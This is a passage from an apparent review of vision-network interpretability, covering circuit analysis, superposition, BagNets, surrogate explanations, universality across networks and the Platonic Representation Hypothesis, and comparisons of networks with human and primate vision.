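The replacement leaves out how information moves around the image, because it averages over patches and covers attention only indirectly, through gradients. It can show that "green" and "round" features contribute to the Granny Smith feature, but not how the ViT works out that the green patches belong to the round object.

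Intervening on the ViT itself is a more direct test. ImageNet's freight cars often carry graffiti, and the circuit for one such photograph contained a graffiti feature. Kim and colleagues looked for similar unwanted features in seven classes and removed them from the ViT. They then measured how reliably the network's scores separated images of the real object from images containing only the misleading cue. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, the ViT improved from 0.854 to 0.904. A method that analyses all the training images for each class reached 0.917. Overall ImageNet accuracy fell only from 84.9 to 84.8 per cent, although large losses in seven of 1,000 classes could have little effect on that figure. The improved separation is strong evidence that the circuits had identified features the ViT uses.

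### Toy networks with superposition

The best-known toy network in *Toy Models of Superposition* has to squeeze five numbers into two and then recover all five:

h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each of the five numbers in x represents an invented feature, and the training error weights some features more heavily than others. W maps each feature to a vector in a plane. If the features are nearly always present, the trained model represents the two most important ones with vectors at right angles and drops the other three. If each feature is absent 80 per cent of the time, the model represents four features as two pairs of opposite vectors. At 90 per cent, it represents all five, and their vectors form a pentagon.

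The pentagon shows why rarity matters. Neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is 0.31. With arrows of length 1.2, a single feature with value 1 produces 1.45 in its own output, 0.45 in those of its two neighbours, and negative values in the other two. Setting b to −0.45 and applying the ReLU turns these into 1 and four zeros, so the network recovers the input exactly. If two neighbouring features are present together, each comes out as 1.45 instead of 1, an error the network can tolerate if it seldom occurs.

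The toy model offers a possible explanation for units like the one in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which rarely occupy the same spot in a photograph. It shows that ordinary training can produce such mixtures when features are rare enough, but not that this happened in InceptionV1. The researchers chose the toy model's features and knew exactly how often each one occurred. Nobody has a list of ImageNet's features and their frequencies, and many of those features occur together, as fur and snouts do. According to the paper, it is "very unclear" what to generalise to real networks.

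### Classifying from small patches alone

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) instead trained a simpler network on the original task. Their BagNets are ResNet-50s with most of the 3-by-3 filters replaced with 1-by-1 filters, so each value in the last convolutional layer depends on at most a small square of the image, measuring 9, 17 or 33 pixels on a side. A BagNet computes the evidence for each class in every square separately, then averages it over the image, so the arrangement of the squares doesn't affect the result.

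A BagNet using 17-pixel squares had the correct class among its top five answers 80.5 per cent of the time, about as often as AlexNet. One using 33-pixel squares did so 87.6 per cent of the time, not far below the 90.1 per cent of VGG-16, an ordinary CNN. Because a BagNet simply averages the evidence from the squares, anyone can look up which squares raised a score. The evidence for "tench", a fish, came largely from fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera.

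These results show that a network can do well on ImageNet without using the arrangement of an object's parts, so high accuracy is no evidence that an ordinary CNN uses it. Ordinary CNNs may still use it, since a network could also assign the same labels by recognising whole outlines.

Brendel and Bethge therefore compared BagNets with ordinary CNNs more directly. The class scores of the 33-pixel BagNet correlated at 0.88 with those of VGG-16, but two accurate networks will agree to some extent simply because both are usually right. A better test uses the fact that a BagNet's evidence adds up. If S(x) is the class score for image x, then covering several well-separated squares at once should lower it by the sum of the separate drops:

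S(x) − S(x, all covered) = Σᵢ [S(x) − S(x, square i covered)]

VGG-16 came close to this for squares more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate CNNs departed from it more.

They also covered the 100 small patches that a heat map ranked highest, about 13 per cent of the image, and recorded the probability the network still assigned to its original answer. A lower probability means that the network depended more on those patches. The table compares maps from the 17-pixel BagNet with the best of four saliency methods, which, unlike the BagNet, had full access to the network being tested.

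| Network under test | BagNet's map | Best saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.151 | 0.162 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.263 | 0.379 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.371 | 0.479 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.326 | 0.423 |

The BagNet's maps did better for every network. Covering patches may itself confuse a CNN, but that problem applied to both kinds of map. The same regions evidently matter to BagNets and to ordinary CNNs, though this doesn't show that the networks use them in the same way. The deeper networks also lost less confidence, which Brendel and Bethge take as a sign that these networks use larger spatial relationships.

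A third comparison is less convincing. VGG-16 still classified 79.4 per cent of images correctly after an algorithm had scrambled them into textures, which made them much harder for people to recognise. But the algorithm preserves statistics of a network's hidden activations, so it probably keeps much of the information VGG-16 needs. It is also known not to work for ResNets and DenseNets.

The shuffling experiments on ResNet-50 don't settle the question either, because the 6-by-6 shuffle would also damage nearly all of the evidence a BagNet uses. The tiles are about 37 pixels wide, so only about 2 per cent of the possible 33-pixel squares fit inside a single tile. Describing a CNN as a bag of small patches is therefore a fair approximation for VGG-16 and a poorer one for deeper networks.

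### Must a simplified explanation be wrong?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explanations of this kind "must be wrong". If a simpler model matched the original completely, people could use it instead. If it matches 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the user can't tell when.

This shows that a surrogate leaves something out, but not that it leaves out anything important. Rudin's further argument is a stronger objection because it applies even to surrogates that predict almost perfectly. COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so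 a surrogate can predict the scores from race even if COMPAS doesn't use race. Similarly, a surrogate could predict a network's labels from dog bodies when the network used fur.

Rudin's remedy is to use models that people can understand in the first place. BagNets partly do this, because they add up exactly the evidence they report for each square. But a deep network still computes that evidence, and the heat map doesn't show what in the square produced it. Built-in explanations can also mislead, as ProtoPNet's mismatched bird parts showed.

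A reply to Rudin comes from the philosophy of science. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, reports an argument by Will Fleisher that methods such as LIME resemble idealised scientific models, which help people understand things although they are false. They simplify, show which factors make a difference, and isolate one causal pattern among many. The standard example is the ideal gas law, which treats gas particles as if they never interacted. They do interact, but at low pressure and high temperature this has almost no effect on the relation between pressure, volume and temperature. The law leaves the interactions out, which makes it clear that they don't matter under those conditions.

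The reply shows that a false model can still be useful, but it leaves open whether LIME is a good idealisation. Sullivan's comparison with a Dutch government model of nitrogen pollution shows why that needs separate evidence. The model counted deposits from roads only up to 5 kilometres away but followed those from farms much further. This saved computing time, but it affected the quantity people wanted to know by shifting the blame from motorways to farms.

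### Tests for a good idealisation

Physicists can check the ideal gas law by adding correction terms for interactions between molecules and seeing whether the terms are negligible. At high pressure they are not, so physicists use another equation. Sullivan proposes comparable tests for explanations that use a simpler model to represent a network.

- Same outputs: b(x) = e(x) for every input x.
- Elimination: if the explanation marks a set of features as irrelevant, removing any of them leaves the network's decision unchanged.
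- A probabilistic version of either, in which the condition has to hold with a probability above some threshold.

Sullivan concludes that LIME and similar methods fail. In an earlier study, the best method agreed with the network about 85 per cent of the time, and LIME often did worse. Other researchers built classifiers for which LIME's explanations hid the most important feature.

The verdict rests on a review of published results and is more secure for some uses than others. Requiring the same output for every input is a harsh test for LIME, which is meant only as a local approximation. Elimination is fairer because it applies to one decision at a time. Sullivan knew of no experiment that had tested explanations this way, but Jain and colleagues came close when they removed the least relevant patches of an image first. Their ResNet-50 often failed because it reacted to the black pixels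 that replaced the patches. A failed elimination test can therefore result from the removal method rather than a flaw in the explanation.

Sullivan also considers using several methods together, as chemists use incompatible models of the same molecule. An attack designed to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, another method that scores the importance of features. But there is no accepted rule for what to conclude when the methods disagree.

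### Explaining the network or explaining the world

Sullivan distinguishes between asking how a network reaches its outputs and asking how the world works. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that answering the first question never answers the second, no matter how accurate the network or how faithful the explanation.

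One example comes from networks that detected a viral infection from chest X-rays. Saliency maps highlighted, among other regions, the letters that label the left and right sides of the body. Swapping these letters between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size, which confirmed that the networks relied on the letters. The letters have nothing to do with the disease and predicted it only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. On images from new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

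More data would not always expose such a cue. If sick patients lay differently on the table in every hospital that researchers can test, a network that uses posture would give the same answers as one that uses signs of disease. To tell the two apart, researchers would need an image, real or edited, of a sick patient in a healthy patient's posture, and creating one requires knowledge from outside the network. Even two networks that agree on every possible image could reach their answers by different steps.

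The same is true of a network and its surrogate, so Sullivan's first test can't support a claim about the network's inner steps. Oh and Jin accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses about the world, provided independent evidence backs them up.

### Conditions for using a simplified model

These arguments suggest that a simplified model should have a stated purpose and a known range. Its users should also have evidence that what it leaves out doesn't matter for that purpose, and should check its predictions by intervening on the network.

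LIME's simplified models can reasonably count as explanations when the purpose is to find suspicious cues, such as the snow. A bigger problem is the range over which they are accurate. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare local approximations to Newtonian physics, which engineers can rely on because they know where it breaks down, and complain that the field generally avoids testing and documenting such limits. Documenting them would be easy for the zebra function, because the line's error is exactly 4(x − 0.2)², which is at most 0.04 for x between 0.1 and 0.3. A real network has no such formula, but Ribeiro and colleagues note that LIME's user can measure how well its model fits the network on the altered copies. This measurement covers only copies with grey patches. To check the explanation itself, an experimenter could replace the snow behind a husky with grass and see whether the label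 changes.

The best evidence for the residual replacement model comes from intervention, since removing the graffiti feature and its counterparts had the intended effect on the ViT. Its omissions are less well justified, because nobody has shown that averaging over patches is harmless, and it almost certainly isn't for questions about how a ViT combines parts of an image. The hand-built curve detectors for InceptionV1 are also a replacement, and their limits are better known. They work on drawn curves but fail on varied colours and textures.

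Brendel and Bethge suggest using BagNets to find a lower bound on how well a task can be solved from small patches. This use involves no idealisation, because a BagNet only has to be accurate on the task. The description of VGG-16 as a "bag of patches" has a measured limit, since the evidence from image parts stops adding up when they are less than about 30 pixels apart. Anyone who wants to apply the description to another CNN can first repeat the covering experiment on that network.

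Toy models of superposition are useful for showing that an effect is possible and how it could arise. Using them to explain a particular vision network requires changing superposition in that network, which Gorton and Lewis said nobody knew how to do in isolation. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) offers a candidate method: in toy networks, adjusting weight decay, a training setting that controls how strongly weights shrink towards zero, changed how many of the 1,000 features the network represented. Weight decay could also be adjusted in a CNN, but this would alter much else besides superposition, so a change in the CNN's behaviour would still have several possible causes.

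## How far a finding carries to other networks and other images

An explanation that passes its tests on one trained network may fail on another, even if the two differ only in their random seed. They might also differ in architecture, size, training images or objective, such as matching captions instead of naming objects. The explanation may also fail on the same network when the images change, for example from photographs to sketches. Each of these extensions needs its own evidence, since a channel that reappears in AlexNet with every seed may have no counterpart in a ViT.

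### Another seed

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four AlexNets on ImageNet from different seeds. The networks were almost equally accurate, at 58.65 to 58.84 per cent. To find out whether two of them had learned the same features, the researchers correlated each unit's activations in one network with those of every unit in the same layer of the other.

Li and colleagues compared units between networks trained from different seeds. In the first layer, the best-matched units correlated at nearly 1 and the worst at about 0.3, so only some units reappear with a new seed. Matches were closest in the first layer and poorest in the fourth. Some units matched much less well when each could have only one partner. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six units to cover the variation among faces while another uses five, which leaves one unit without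 a partner. They also found that groups of units in two networks covered similar subspaces but divided them up differently, much as sparse autoencoders trained from different seeds do.

The finding that a layer has directions for faces is more likely to hold for a network trained from another seed than the finding that a specific channel detects faces. Even a close match between two channels doesn't prove that they detect the same thing, because a fur detector and a dog-body detector would also correlate.

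### Another architecture

Olah and colleagues claimed universality, meaning that similar features and circuits form across networks and tasks. Their evidence was two kinds of early feature, curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, which they had seen in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a 50-layer ResNet, and in networks trained to recognise places. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other, as at the edge of an object against a blurred background.

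They call this evidence anecdotal and set a higher standard for proof. Researchers would have to show that many networks form the same features, not just correlated ones, and that similar weights connect those features in each network. Two early features in a few CNNs fall well short of that standard, and the seed comparison would lead us to expect the most agreement in early layers.

### What 162 networks share

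*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, covering 162 networks, including 99 CNNs and 51 transformers. It compares how the networks group images rather than matching their units.

1. Show each network 22,248 photographs, 12 from each of 1,854 object categories, and record the activations z in the layer before the output.
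2. Compute the similarity of every two photographs, which is 1 if their activations are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart:

   Sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

3. Approximate this table as S ≈ WWᵀ, where W has a row for each photograph, 50 columns and no negative numbers. Each column is a dimension. It might, for example, give high weights to animals and zero to everything else.
4. Pair the dimensions of every two networks one to one and compute the squared cosine between partners. A dimension's universality is its average over the other 161 networks, corrected for chance.

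If a dimension gives a weight of 1 to two photographs and its partner gives a weight of 1 to only one of them, the squared cosine is 0.5. Universality ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. In practice, the highest possible score is below 1, because even repeated decompositions of the same network typically agreed at only 0.84. Calling a dimension that scores 0.54 "universal" is still generous, because the score could mean that it recurs moderately well in every network or very well in only about half of them.

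People looked at the 64 highest-weighted photographs for each of 1,059 dimensions. They found no common concept or appearance in 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions and 4 per cent of the most universal. Of the most universal, 80 per cent grouped photographs by a concept, sometimes together with a shared appearance. But universality was uncorrelated (0.01) with how much removing a dimension worsened the approximation of a network's own table of similarities. Someone who studied only the most universal dimensions would miss much of how each network organises images.

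Mahner and colleagues also compared groups of networks that differed mainly in one respect. The last column gives the share of variation in universality that this difference explains, where they report it.

| What differed | Networks | Significant effect? | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 | No | 7% |
| Training task (naming, 3D, geometric or 2D) | 23 | Yes | 60% |
| Type of training without labels | 10 | No | – |
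| Training on images alone, with captions, or both | 9 | No | 38% |
| Smaller or larger version of ImageNet | 12 | No | – |

The paper concludes that no single factor accounts for universality. This holds for the table as a whole, but comparisons of nine or ten networks can easily miss a large effect, and the training task clearly mattered. Networks trained on the narrow tasks in the second row had average scores of 0.05 to 0.12, depending on the type of task, compared with a median of 0.22 for the full set. Training images may matter too. Among four networks that differed only in their training images, the one trained on faces scored 0.056 and those trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106. The results suggest that networks share more when their training covers many kinds of object, and that architecture makes less difference.

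### Other images

Mahner and colleagues repeated the analysis with ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in cluttered rooms and from unusual angles. The networks ranked in much the same order by average universality on both sets of photographs, with a correlation of 0.81, but this doesn't show that the same dimensions reappear.

The images in both collections also show everyday objects. Networks relied on considerably different cues in medical and satellite images, so agreement about chairs and dogs is weak evidence of agreement about tissue samples.

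### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. They measure agreement by nearest neighbours. For each image i, let N_A(i) be the k images that network A represents most similarly to it, and N_B(i) the same for network B. Then

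agreement = average of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k over all images

If two networks share three of an image's ten nearest neighbours, their agreement score for that image is 0.3. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wider range of tasks agreed more with one another. Better language models, given captions instead of pictures, also agreed more with vision models, though the score reached only 0.16.

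Huh and colleagues offer three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove a result for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one image and exactly one description. A network that learns which observations occur together will, under certain conditions, represent the similarity of observations a and b as

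log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

The probabilities are the same whether the observations are images or words, so both kinds of network arrive at the same similarities. Huh and colleagues accept that the proof does not apply to real captions, because they leave out much of what is in a picture.

### How the measure affects the answer

Unrelated networks can also score above zero. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the nearest-neighbour score for two unrelated networks averages k/(n − 1) for k neighbours among n images, or about 0.01 for 10 neighbours among 1,024 images. For centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two networks' similarities across all pairs of images, the chance level rises as the networks get wider. Studies also tend to report only the best-matching pair of layers, which can raise the scores of deeper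 networks because they have more pairs to choose from.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption belonged to which image, repeated the whole analysis many times and took as a threshold t the score that only about 5 per cent of shuffles exceed:

calibrated score = (observed score − t) / (1 − t), or 0 if this is negative

Calibration lowers an observed similarity score of 0.40 to 0.20 when the threshold is 0.25. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. This suggests that networks converge on which images are close together but not on the distances between them.

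Two networks can easily agree on which images are nearest neighbours but disagree on the distances between them. Suppose one network places three images at 0, 1 and 3 on a line and another places them at 0, 1 and 100. Every image has the same nearest neighbour in both, but the distances are very different. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the distinction between matching neighbours and matching distances matters more than whether a measure is local or global. The paper compares minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the images. Agreement on the links survived calibration and generally rose with model capacity, but this trend flattened as the link lengths were required to agree more closely.

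Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute parts of both studies. On the vision–language pairs they examined, about 88 per cent of the shared tree links joined an image to its nearest neighbour, so the tree added little to the local measure. They also show that calibrating the maximum over layers can itself remove a trend. When they compared fixed layers instead, calibrated CKA still rose with the size of the language model. Whether networks converge on overall distances is therefore still open.

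Measured agreement between models also depends on the number of images. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared DINOv2 with a language model, keeping the number of nearest neighbours, k, at 10. Agreement fell from 0.135 with 1,024 images to 0.008 with 15 million. In a small collection, both models may pick the same vehicles as neighbours of a car because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the vision model can find cars in the same pose, while the language model can find captions about the same make. When k grew in proportion to the collection, agreement was stable, which suggests that the two models share broad categories but not fine detail. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop to this change of scale.

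Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two vision models, still scored 0.35 to 0.62 in the large collections. Most of this dispute is about whether vision models agree with language models, and the evidence that vision networks agree with each other is considerably stronger. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) also reports support for the hypothesis among networks that predict how a scene will change, within limits set by their architecture.

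*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the alignment between networks may reflect spurious correlation rather than a shared reality. Shuffling controls for chance agreement, but it can't rule out a common cause such as overlapping training data.

### Do more accurate networks agree more?

*Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a linear model could predict one vision network's activations from another's on new images. The predictions were better between networks with higher ImageNet accuracy. Those networks' activations also had a lower local intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which activations vary within a small neighbourhood. The link between this dimension and accuracy weakened when Yu and colleagues used larger neighbourhoods.

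Most of these results come from ConvNeXts, a single family of CNNs. The trends persisted in a sample that added 20 ResNets, 8 ResMLPs and 3 ViTs, but networks agreed much more within a family than across families. Networks trained on larger datasets were more accurate and also agreed more, so accuracy itself may not cause the agreement.

Mahner and colleagues found no relation between universality and ImageNet accuracy in 101 networks (correlation −0.04). This is compatible with the finding that more accurate networks are more alike when compared using a linear model. If one network stretches a direction that another compresses, a linear model can undo the difference. But the stretching changes the similarities between images, and therefore the dimensions that Mahner and colleagues extract. More accurate networks are thus more alike only on some measures and in some samples of networks.

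### The same representation, used differently

Two networks whose representations agree perfectly may still use them differently. Suppose the last hidden layers of networks A and B hold the same two numbers for every image. The first, s, is 1 if the image has stripes, and the second, o, is 1 if it has a horse-like outline. Each network answers "zebra" if its score is above 1.5.

score of A = 2s

score of B = s + o

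| Image | s | o | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Horse | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Plain sofa | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Striped sofa | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The networks give the same answers for the first three images, and any measure of similarity applied to this layer will give a perfect score. But A labels the striped sofa a zebra and B doesn't, so the claim that stripes alone are enough for the label holds only for A.

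Model stitching would not reveal the difference either. This method, which Huh and colleagues trace to Lenc and Vedaldi, joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained layer, and tests whether the combination still works. Here it could work perfectly even though the later layers use the activations differently from the layers they replaced. To find the difference, researchers would have to intervene in both networks, for example by changing s from 0 to 1 on a photograph of a plain sofa.

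Networks can also behave alike even though their representations differ, as in two 2025 studies that Koepke and colleagues cite. In the model of fly vision, the sets of cell types sufficient to preserve sensitivity to direction also varied between trained versions.

### What counts as a sample of vision networks

A claim that "vision networks do X" needs a sample that represents vision networks. If n networks drawn at random all do X, the share of exceptions in the whole population could still be, with 95 per cent confidence, as high as

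1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If every network in a random sample has a property, the share of all networks that lack it could still be as high as 53 per cent for a sample of four, or 1.8 per cent for a sample of 162, at 95 per cent confidence. Real samples are less informative because nobody draws them at random, and many public networks are variants of one design or share training images. Huh and colleagues add that researchers' preferences and the available hardware influence which models exist, so some of the similarity between networks may come from the people who build them.

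A good sample of networks would include several seeds of each design and vary architecture, training images and objective separately. The study should report how many networks the finding holds for, since an average can hide exceptions. It should also use images from more than one source. If the finding describes a mechanism, the researchers also need to intervene in each network.

Mahner and colleagues come closest to this standard. Their study supports the claim that publicly available vision networks tend to share some dimensions for kinds of object, at least for photographs of everyday things. It doesn't isolate the effect of the random seed or show how the networks use these dimensions. Huh and colleagues also compared a reasonably broad sample, 78 vision models, to support their claim that more capable models agree more about which images are nearest neighbours.

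The claim that CNNs prefer texture was first based on four CNNs trained on ImageNet, and retraining one of those architectures on repainted images reversed the preference. The claim that curve detectors form in all vision networks is plausible for CNNs trained on photographs, but the published comparison covers only a handful of them. The evidence on circuits comes from even fewer networks. Researchers traced the curve circuit in InceptionV1 and the class circuits in two ViTs, which is too few to say how vision networks in general detect a curve or recognise a zebra.

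## What vision networks show about human and animal vision

Evidence that a network "sees as people do" comes from comparing their answers to the same images, from using the network to predict brain recordings and, in a few animals, from electrical stimulation of the brain. This evidence is less direct than evidence from comparing two networks, because researchers can read and change every activation in both networks but have no such access to a brain.

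### Errors on the same images

Suppose a person and a network each classify 80 of 100 images correctly. They may fail on the same 20 images or on mostly different ones, and their accuracy is the same either way. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, separate these cases with a measure called error consistency:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

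Here c_obs is the share of images that two observers both get right or both get wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂ made errors independently. In the example, c_exp is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If the person and the network share 15 errors and each makes 5 more that the other doesn't, c_obs is 0.90 and κ is 0.22 / 0.32, or about 0.69. If they share only 4 errors, c_obs is 0.68 and κ is 0.

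On the cue-conflict images from 2018, the average error consistency was 0.331 between people, but only 0.068 between people and a ResNet-50. CORnet-S had a consistency of 0.066 with people, even though its designers had modelled it on the primate visual system and it led Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict brain recordings and behaviour. Its consistency with the ResNet-50 was much higher, at 0.711. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that people and CNNs very likely use different strategies. Low consistency is stronger evidence of different strategies than high consistency would be of a shared one, because two different systems may both fail on the hardest images.

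A large difference in accuracy between two observers also keeps κ low, as Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) stress in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. If one is right on 90 of 100 images and the other on 50, they can agree on at most 60, which limits κ to 0.2. For black silhouettes, where people averaged 75 per cent and CNNs 54, the limit is about 0.56, so unequal accuracy lowers the possible score but doesn't force it close to zero. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) also attributes at least part of the low consistency between people and networks to unequal accuracy. In its analysis of monkeys' neural data, κ averaged 0.13 between networks and brains and 0.22 between the monkeys, a much smaller gap.

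Klein and colleagues prove that when two observers are equally accurate, κ equals the probability that one copies the other's response, assuming it answers independently the rest of the time. But estimates of κ are noisy. Even with 400 images, the 95 per cent confidence interval can span 0.2, roughly the gap between people and networks in an influential 2021 comparison of 52 networks. When Klein and colleagues resampled the data from that comparison, people were still clearly more consistent with one another than networks were with people. The ranking of the networks was much less certain, because every network's interval overlapped with its neighbours'. On Brain-Score's version of the test, any of the top ten networks except the leader could have been second. A small lead in such a ranking is therefore no reason to call one network more human-like than another.

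### Images that divide the models

Ordinary test images are poor at distinguishing accurate networks because the networks agree on most of them. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, therefore synthesised images on which two models disagree. Starting from random noise, they adjusted the pixels to raise the score

c = min{p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7)}

where p_A(7) is the probability that model A gives to a 7 being in the image. If A gives 0.90 to a 7 and 0.05 to a 3, while B gives 0.80 to a 3 and 0.10 to a 7, the score is 0.80. A person who looks at the image can't agree with both models, so the answer always counts against at least one.

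Thirty people rated 720 such images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits, judging how likely each digit was to be present. When both models were ordinary classifiers, the image often looked like no digit at all, which was evidence against both as models of human vision. The best predictor of people's ratings was a generative model, which learns what images of each digit look like and then picks the digit that best explains the input. In a second experiment with small photographs, the best predictor was a classifier whose training also included a generative objective. Neither model predicted a person's ratings as well as the average rating of the other participants did.

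These results suggest that human recognition may involve something generative, but the ranking of the models depends on the mix of images. On the ordinary digits alone, the standard classifiers predicted people's ratings better than the generative model did. On the controversial photographs alone, the partly generative classifier was not significantly better than networks trained to resist adversarial attacks. A correct model of human recognition should be best on every set of images, and none of these models was.

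### Images that a network treats as the same

Recognition requires ignoring some differences, such as the angle of the light on a face. Ignoring a difference in this way is called an invariance, and a network may have different invariances from a person. For example, a unit that computes x₁ + x₂ gives the same output for the pixel values (3, 1) and (0, 4), so any later layer that depends only on this unit also responds identically to both. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for such pairs in whole networks.

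1. Show the network a photograph and record the activations at one stage.
2. Start from random noise and adjust its pixels until it produces nearly the same activations at that stage.
3. Check that the match is far closer than between two random photographs, and that the network gives the new image the same label.
4. Ask people to sort the new image into one of 16 categories.

A model metamer is an image generated to produce nearly the same activations as a photograph at a chosen stage of a network. If people share the network's invariances, they should put the metamer in the same category as the photograph. In tests of ten standard vision networks, people recognised metamers from early stages but were close to chance on metamers from the latest stages. Many of these late-stage metamers looked like noise. Networks trained without labels gave similar results.

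Training a CNN on repainted images makes it rely more on shape, as people do, but it didn't make the network's metamers any easier for people to recognise. A network can therefore become more human-like in the cue it relies on without becoming more human-like in what it ignores. Training on adversarial examples did make metamers easier to recognise, though people still recognised those from late stages of the network less well than photographs. Metamers reveal a network's insensitivity to changes that are obvious to people, whereas adversarial examples reveal its sensitivity to changes that people can't see.

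Other networks usually couldn't recognise the metamers that people couldn't recognise, so many of the invariances seem to be peculiar to one network. People might have peculiar invariances of their own, but nobody can synthesise metamers for an individual brain to find out. Feather and colleagues reply that changes to training and architecture greatly reduced these invariances in networks, so they aren't inevitable in a recognition system. This shows what is possible for networks, but not how many such invariances people have.

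Failing the test is evidence against a network as a full account of human recognition. Passing is only weak evidence for it, because even a network that simply copied its input would pass, since its only metamers would be the original photographs.

### Predicting brain recordings

To compare a network with a brain, researchers show both the same images and try to predict the recordings from the activations. The recordings may come from electrodes or from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood flow in small volumes of brain called voxels. If X holds one layer's activations, with a row for each image, and Y holds the recordings, a common method finds the weights W that minimise

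‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The second term keeps the weights small, which helps prevent overfitting. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual recordings for images left out of the fitting. Researchers often try every layer and report the best. Much of this work concerns the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the visual system that is important for recognising objects.

A good score means that a weighted sum of activations varies with the recordings, which can happen for several reasons. Suppose a neuron responds to faces and a unit in the network responds to skin colour. The two usually occur together in ordinary photographs, so the unit will predict the neuron well. Grey photographs of faces would reveal the difference, but a collection of natural images may not include any.

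Some of the fit between vision networks and brains comes from the architecture alone. *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models* (Mehta and Bonner, 2026) reports that an untrained network matched the first visual area of macaques better than any trained one did, though trained networks did better in later areas. The fit also depends on which layers are compared with the brain. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* reports that units from two or three layers often predict neurons in V4, an intermediate visual area, better than units from one layer. Benchmarks such as Brain-Score are designed on the assumption that each brain area corresponds to a single layer, so they may underrate some networks.

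Networks with similar brain scores can also behave very differently. Across 26 networks, Feather and colleagues found only modest correlations between how well a network predicted V4 or IT and how recognisable its metamers were to people, and neither correlation was significant after correction for multiple tests. Measurement noise can't explain the result for IT, where it would have allowed a correlation of up to 0.92.

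The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues made the general case against such scores in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022). They argue that tests on collections of natural images don't show which features produce a good prediction, so a network that has little in common with biological vision can still score well. They also argue that networks explain almost none of the findings of experimental psychology, and that modellers should try to explain experiments that vary one factor at a time instead of competing for the best prediction.

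The journal published replies alongside the article. In one, a group that included James DiCarlo, one of the founders of this line of research, objected that the critics offered no alternative model and that separate models for separate phenomena would fragment the field. The group proposed adding more human experiments to Brain-Score. In another, Golan, Kriegeskorte and others argued that neural networks are a language for stating hypotheses, so the failure of some networks doesn't refute the approach. They also pointed out that a network, unlike most psychological theories, makes a prediction for any image.

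The replies make a stronger case for using networks than for the benchmark scores. A benchmark with more experiments would still need some that separate faces from skin colour. Network models are compatible with the controlled tests the critics demand. Controversial stimuli and metamers are examples of such tests, and researchers can only make those images with a model that takes pixels as input.

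### Do better networks make better models of the brain?

For some years, networks that classified objects more accurately also predicted IT better. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report that this has reversed. On Brain-Score, the best predictions of IT improved until networks reached about 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, then got worse as accuracy rose further. At their peak, the predictions explained around half of the variation in the recordings. Hundreds of networks from a public library showed a similar reversal on recordings from monkeys that looked at different parts of an image. EVA-02, a network from 2023 that outperforms people on ImageNet, predicted IT no better than a small network from 2019.

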